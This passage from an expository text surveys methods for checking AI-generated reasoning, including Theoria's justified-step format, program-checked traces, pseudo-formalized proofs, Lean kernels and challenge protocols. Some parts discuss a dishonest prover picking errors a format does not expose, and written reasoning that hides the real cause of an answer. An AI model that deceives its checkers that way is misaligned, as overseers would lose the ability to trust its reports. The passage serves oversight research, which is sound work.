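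The prover gives little help in finding its own mistakes. Theron had four small open models state their confidence after every step. Their average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%. Changing the stated confidence to 10% led the models to correct more of their errors, but doing so at correct steps made them abandon sound reasoning. Good checkers also miss errors. *AdvancedMathBench* reports that GPT-5.5 overlooks many errors of kinds it seldom makes.

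### A stated reason for every change

Ordinary prose makes it easy to leave a premise out. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, rewrite an argument so that a missing premise is easier to see. Their system turns it into a series of *states*, each of which lists what the argument has established so far and what it still has to find. Every step from one state to the next must have one of three justifications:

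- a citation of a known result, definition or law
- a computation
- a fact given in the problem.

The justification has to cover everything that changed. If $\Delta(S_{i-1}, S_i)$ is the set of changes between two states, and $L$ is the set of changes that the evidence $e_i$ permits given the earlier state and the problem $P$, the rule is

$$\Delta(S_{i-1}, S_i) \subseteq L(e_i;\, S_{i-1}, P).$$

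Suppose one state contains $x^2 = 3x$ and the next contains $x = 3$, with "divide by $x$" as the computation. Dividing by $x$ is allowed only if $x$ isn't zero, and nothing in the earlier state establishes that. The step fails, though a reader might have let it pass in prose. In the medical report, a step might go from "patients who completed the trial improved" to "patients who received the treatment improved". The cited trial result covers only patients who completed the trial, so it doesn't justify the claim about those who dropped out.

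Saldivar and Slivinski argue that a correct judge will always catch a hidden premise, because either it appears in the new state without a justification, or it doesn't appear and the state is incomplete. The argument is weaker in the second case, because the judge has to notice that something is missing. The format makes this easier by having the judge check one small change at a time.

One model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution. Separate judges then check the starting state and every step, with different instructions for each kind of justification. A filter discards pedantic objections, and the system can attempt a limited number of repairs. It certifies the answer only if everything passes, and otherwise gives no answer.

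Theoria certified answers to 105 of 185 expert questions whose correct answers *HLE-Verified* (2026) had confirmed. Of the certified answers, 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key, while the solver alone was right on 83.8% of all 185 questions. But Theoria also declined 58 questions that the solver had answered correctly.

A much simpler method was just as accurate. When a single model rated its confidence in each answer and the researchers kept the 105 answers with the highest ratings, 97 or 98 were right, depending on the model. But the two approaches made different mistakes. Of the 77 answers that both Theoria and a Claude Opus judge accepted, 74 were right.

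Saldivar and Slivinski also say that all 105 certified answers were at least defensible, but the results from their own panel of four models don't quite support this. Of the nine disputed answers, the panel favored Theoria on two and the answer key on one, and rated the other six ambiguous.

The stronger evidence comes from planted errors. They generated 95 proofs with one error each and gave them to GPT-5.5, either step by step in Theoria's format or as a whole:

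| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by a judge reading the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

The whole difference comes from hidden premises and fabricated citations, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. A wrong sum is just as visible in prose. By the earlier deterrence formula, raising the detection probability for hidden premises from 62.5% to 90.6% cuts the smallest sufficient bond from 60% of the gain from lying to about 10%. But nobody had optimised these errors to fool the judges, and a dishonest prover would choose errors that the format doesn't expose.

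### Running what a program can run

All of Theoria's judges are language models, even for arithmetic. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) leaves as much of the checking as possible to a program. It translates the reasoning into a small formal language with four kinds of step: compute, assume, deduce and conclude. The program runs every computation and checks that each step relies only on earlier ones. If a step multiplies 2 by 15 and the next state records 35, the program reports the mismatch.

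Deductions have to follow a pattern, such as "A implies B, and A is true, so B is true", and a model checks the deductions that a program can't. Anything that doesn't fit goes under an unstructured pattern. The claim that two groups of patients are similar enough to compare would fall under it, so a model would still judge that claim much as before.

For the translation, Zhong and colleagues first have one model list the problem's facts and constraints without seeing the reasoning. A translator that saw the reasoning might leave out the constraint that the reasoning violates. The method improved accuracy in competition mathematics, robot planning and puzzles about family relationships, where the solver used the error reports to correct its work.

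Even a looser structure helps. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. In one olympiad solution, an early result said that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it showed that all the numbers in the set had the same sign. With the two statements side by side, the checker caught the unjustified step.

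In a single run on research proofs that experts had refereed, this method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the whole proof. About the same share of its objections were valid. Published papers were harder. A smaller model made eight attempts at each of 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, and still missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

When rewriting an argument, the translator may also repair or introduce a flaw, so that the checker examines a different argument from the prover's. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in the structured form directly. A system based on challenges could require this, which would also stop a prover from blaming the translator.

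### What formal proof leaves open

In a language such as Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks every inference against fixed rules. A challenger can then dispute only whether the formal statement means what people think it means and whether the kernel is sound.

Lean's kernel will accept a correct proof of a theorem even if the theorem's statement contains a subtle mistake. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a theorem that uses subtraction may not mean what its writer intended. A theorem can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other.

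Suppose a model proves in Lean that a theory in physics is mathematically well defined. Lean's kernel can check the inferences, but people who know the physics must judge whether the formal definitions describe the theory. Saldivar and Slivinski warn that if the definitions don't, the kernel may accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem.

Suppose a model proves that programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their inputs stay below a set size. Someone who reads this as "the library is secure" has misunderstood the claim, even if every line of the proof is correct.

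Challenges to a statement are fairly easy to judge. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and a challenger can often give concrete evidence of an error, such as a case that fits the formal definition but that nobody would count as an example of the intended idea.

The checker can fail too. A bug in how Lean's kernel handled one complicated kind of definition let the kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. People who examined the disproof could see that it was not legitimate. Lean also lets users redefine its syntax, so a file may not mean what it appears to mean. The best protection is to export the proof in a simple format and run it through several independently written kernels. A false proof would then pass only if every kernel had a bug that accepted it, which is much less likely than several language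 models sharing a blind spot.

### Sound steps and a wrong conclusion

Most of the medical report can't be expressed in Lean, and even Theoria's looser format excludes a lot. On graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified all seven in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski say that experimental science would need further kinds of justification, such as measurement and statistical inference.

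Checking each step also doesn't establish that the premises are true. A judge can confirm that a trial reported a benefit, but not that the trial's data were genuine. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) turned a model's explanations of computer code into formal claims and used a program to check what followed from them. This caught six of the model's eight wrong judgements about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. But they did not yet check whether the claims described the code correctly, leaving that for later.

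Checking each step on its own misses some errors. Saldivar and Slivinski give two examples: a starting state in which "at most" has been misread as "at least", and a term whose meaning gradually changes over several steps that each look fine. The medical report's shifting use of "works" is an error of the second kind. The trial that the report omits is even harder to catch, because no step mentions it.

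A model's written reasoning may also not be what produced its answer. Mittal and Arike cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a biasing hint changed a model's answer but didn't appear in its explanation. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps in models' reasoning depended on which others. Only 14.4% of the wrong steps led to a wrong final answer, and 79.6% had no connection to the final answer.

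For a proof, the model's actual reasoning hardly matters, because the conclusion is true if the premises are true and every step is valid. It matters a great deal when the reader has to trust the prover's judgement on a step. The medical report, for example, can list a respectable reason for each of its 20 borderline decisions about trials. If the real reason was that each choice favoured the treatment, the list won't include it.

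### How a list of steps helps a challenger

Numbered steps let a challenger say exactly where the fault is. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses them for this purpose. It finds that having a model divide a long text into steps afterwards is unreliable, because the divisions vary between attempts and the model sometimes alters the text. It is better if the prover numbers the steps before anyone objects.

When each step states its justification, the judge needs to read only the evidence and the states before and after the disputed step. Stated justifications also suit the objections to unexplained claims that Marro and colleagues allow, because a missing justification is easy to see.

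The list also shortens the search. Suppose that 900 of the medical report's 1,000 steps are calculations or quotations that software and models can check reliably, and the other 100 are judgements. A doctor who has time to check 20 steps can ignore the 900. If the false step is one of the judgements, the chance of finding it rises from 2% to 20%, and the smallest bond that deters the lie falls from 49 times the gain to 4 times. Reading all 100 judgements would take about 17 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000 steps.

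If each step also names the earlier steps it relies on, a successful challenge to step 400 shows which later conclusions have lost their support, and only those need to be rechecked. These links also protect an honest prover from irrelevant objections. If a challenger attacks a step that the conclusion never uses, the judge can see this from the links and dismiss the objection without deciding whether the step is true.
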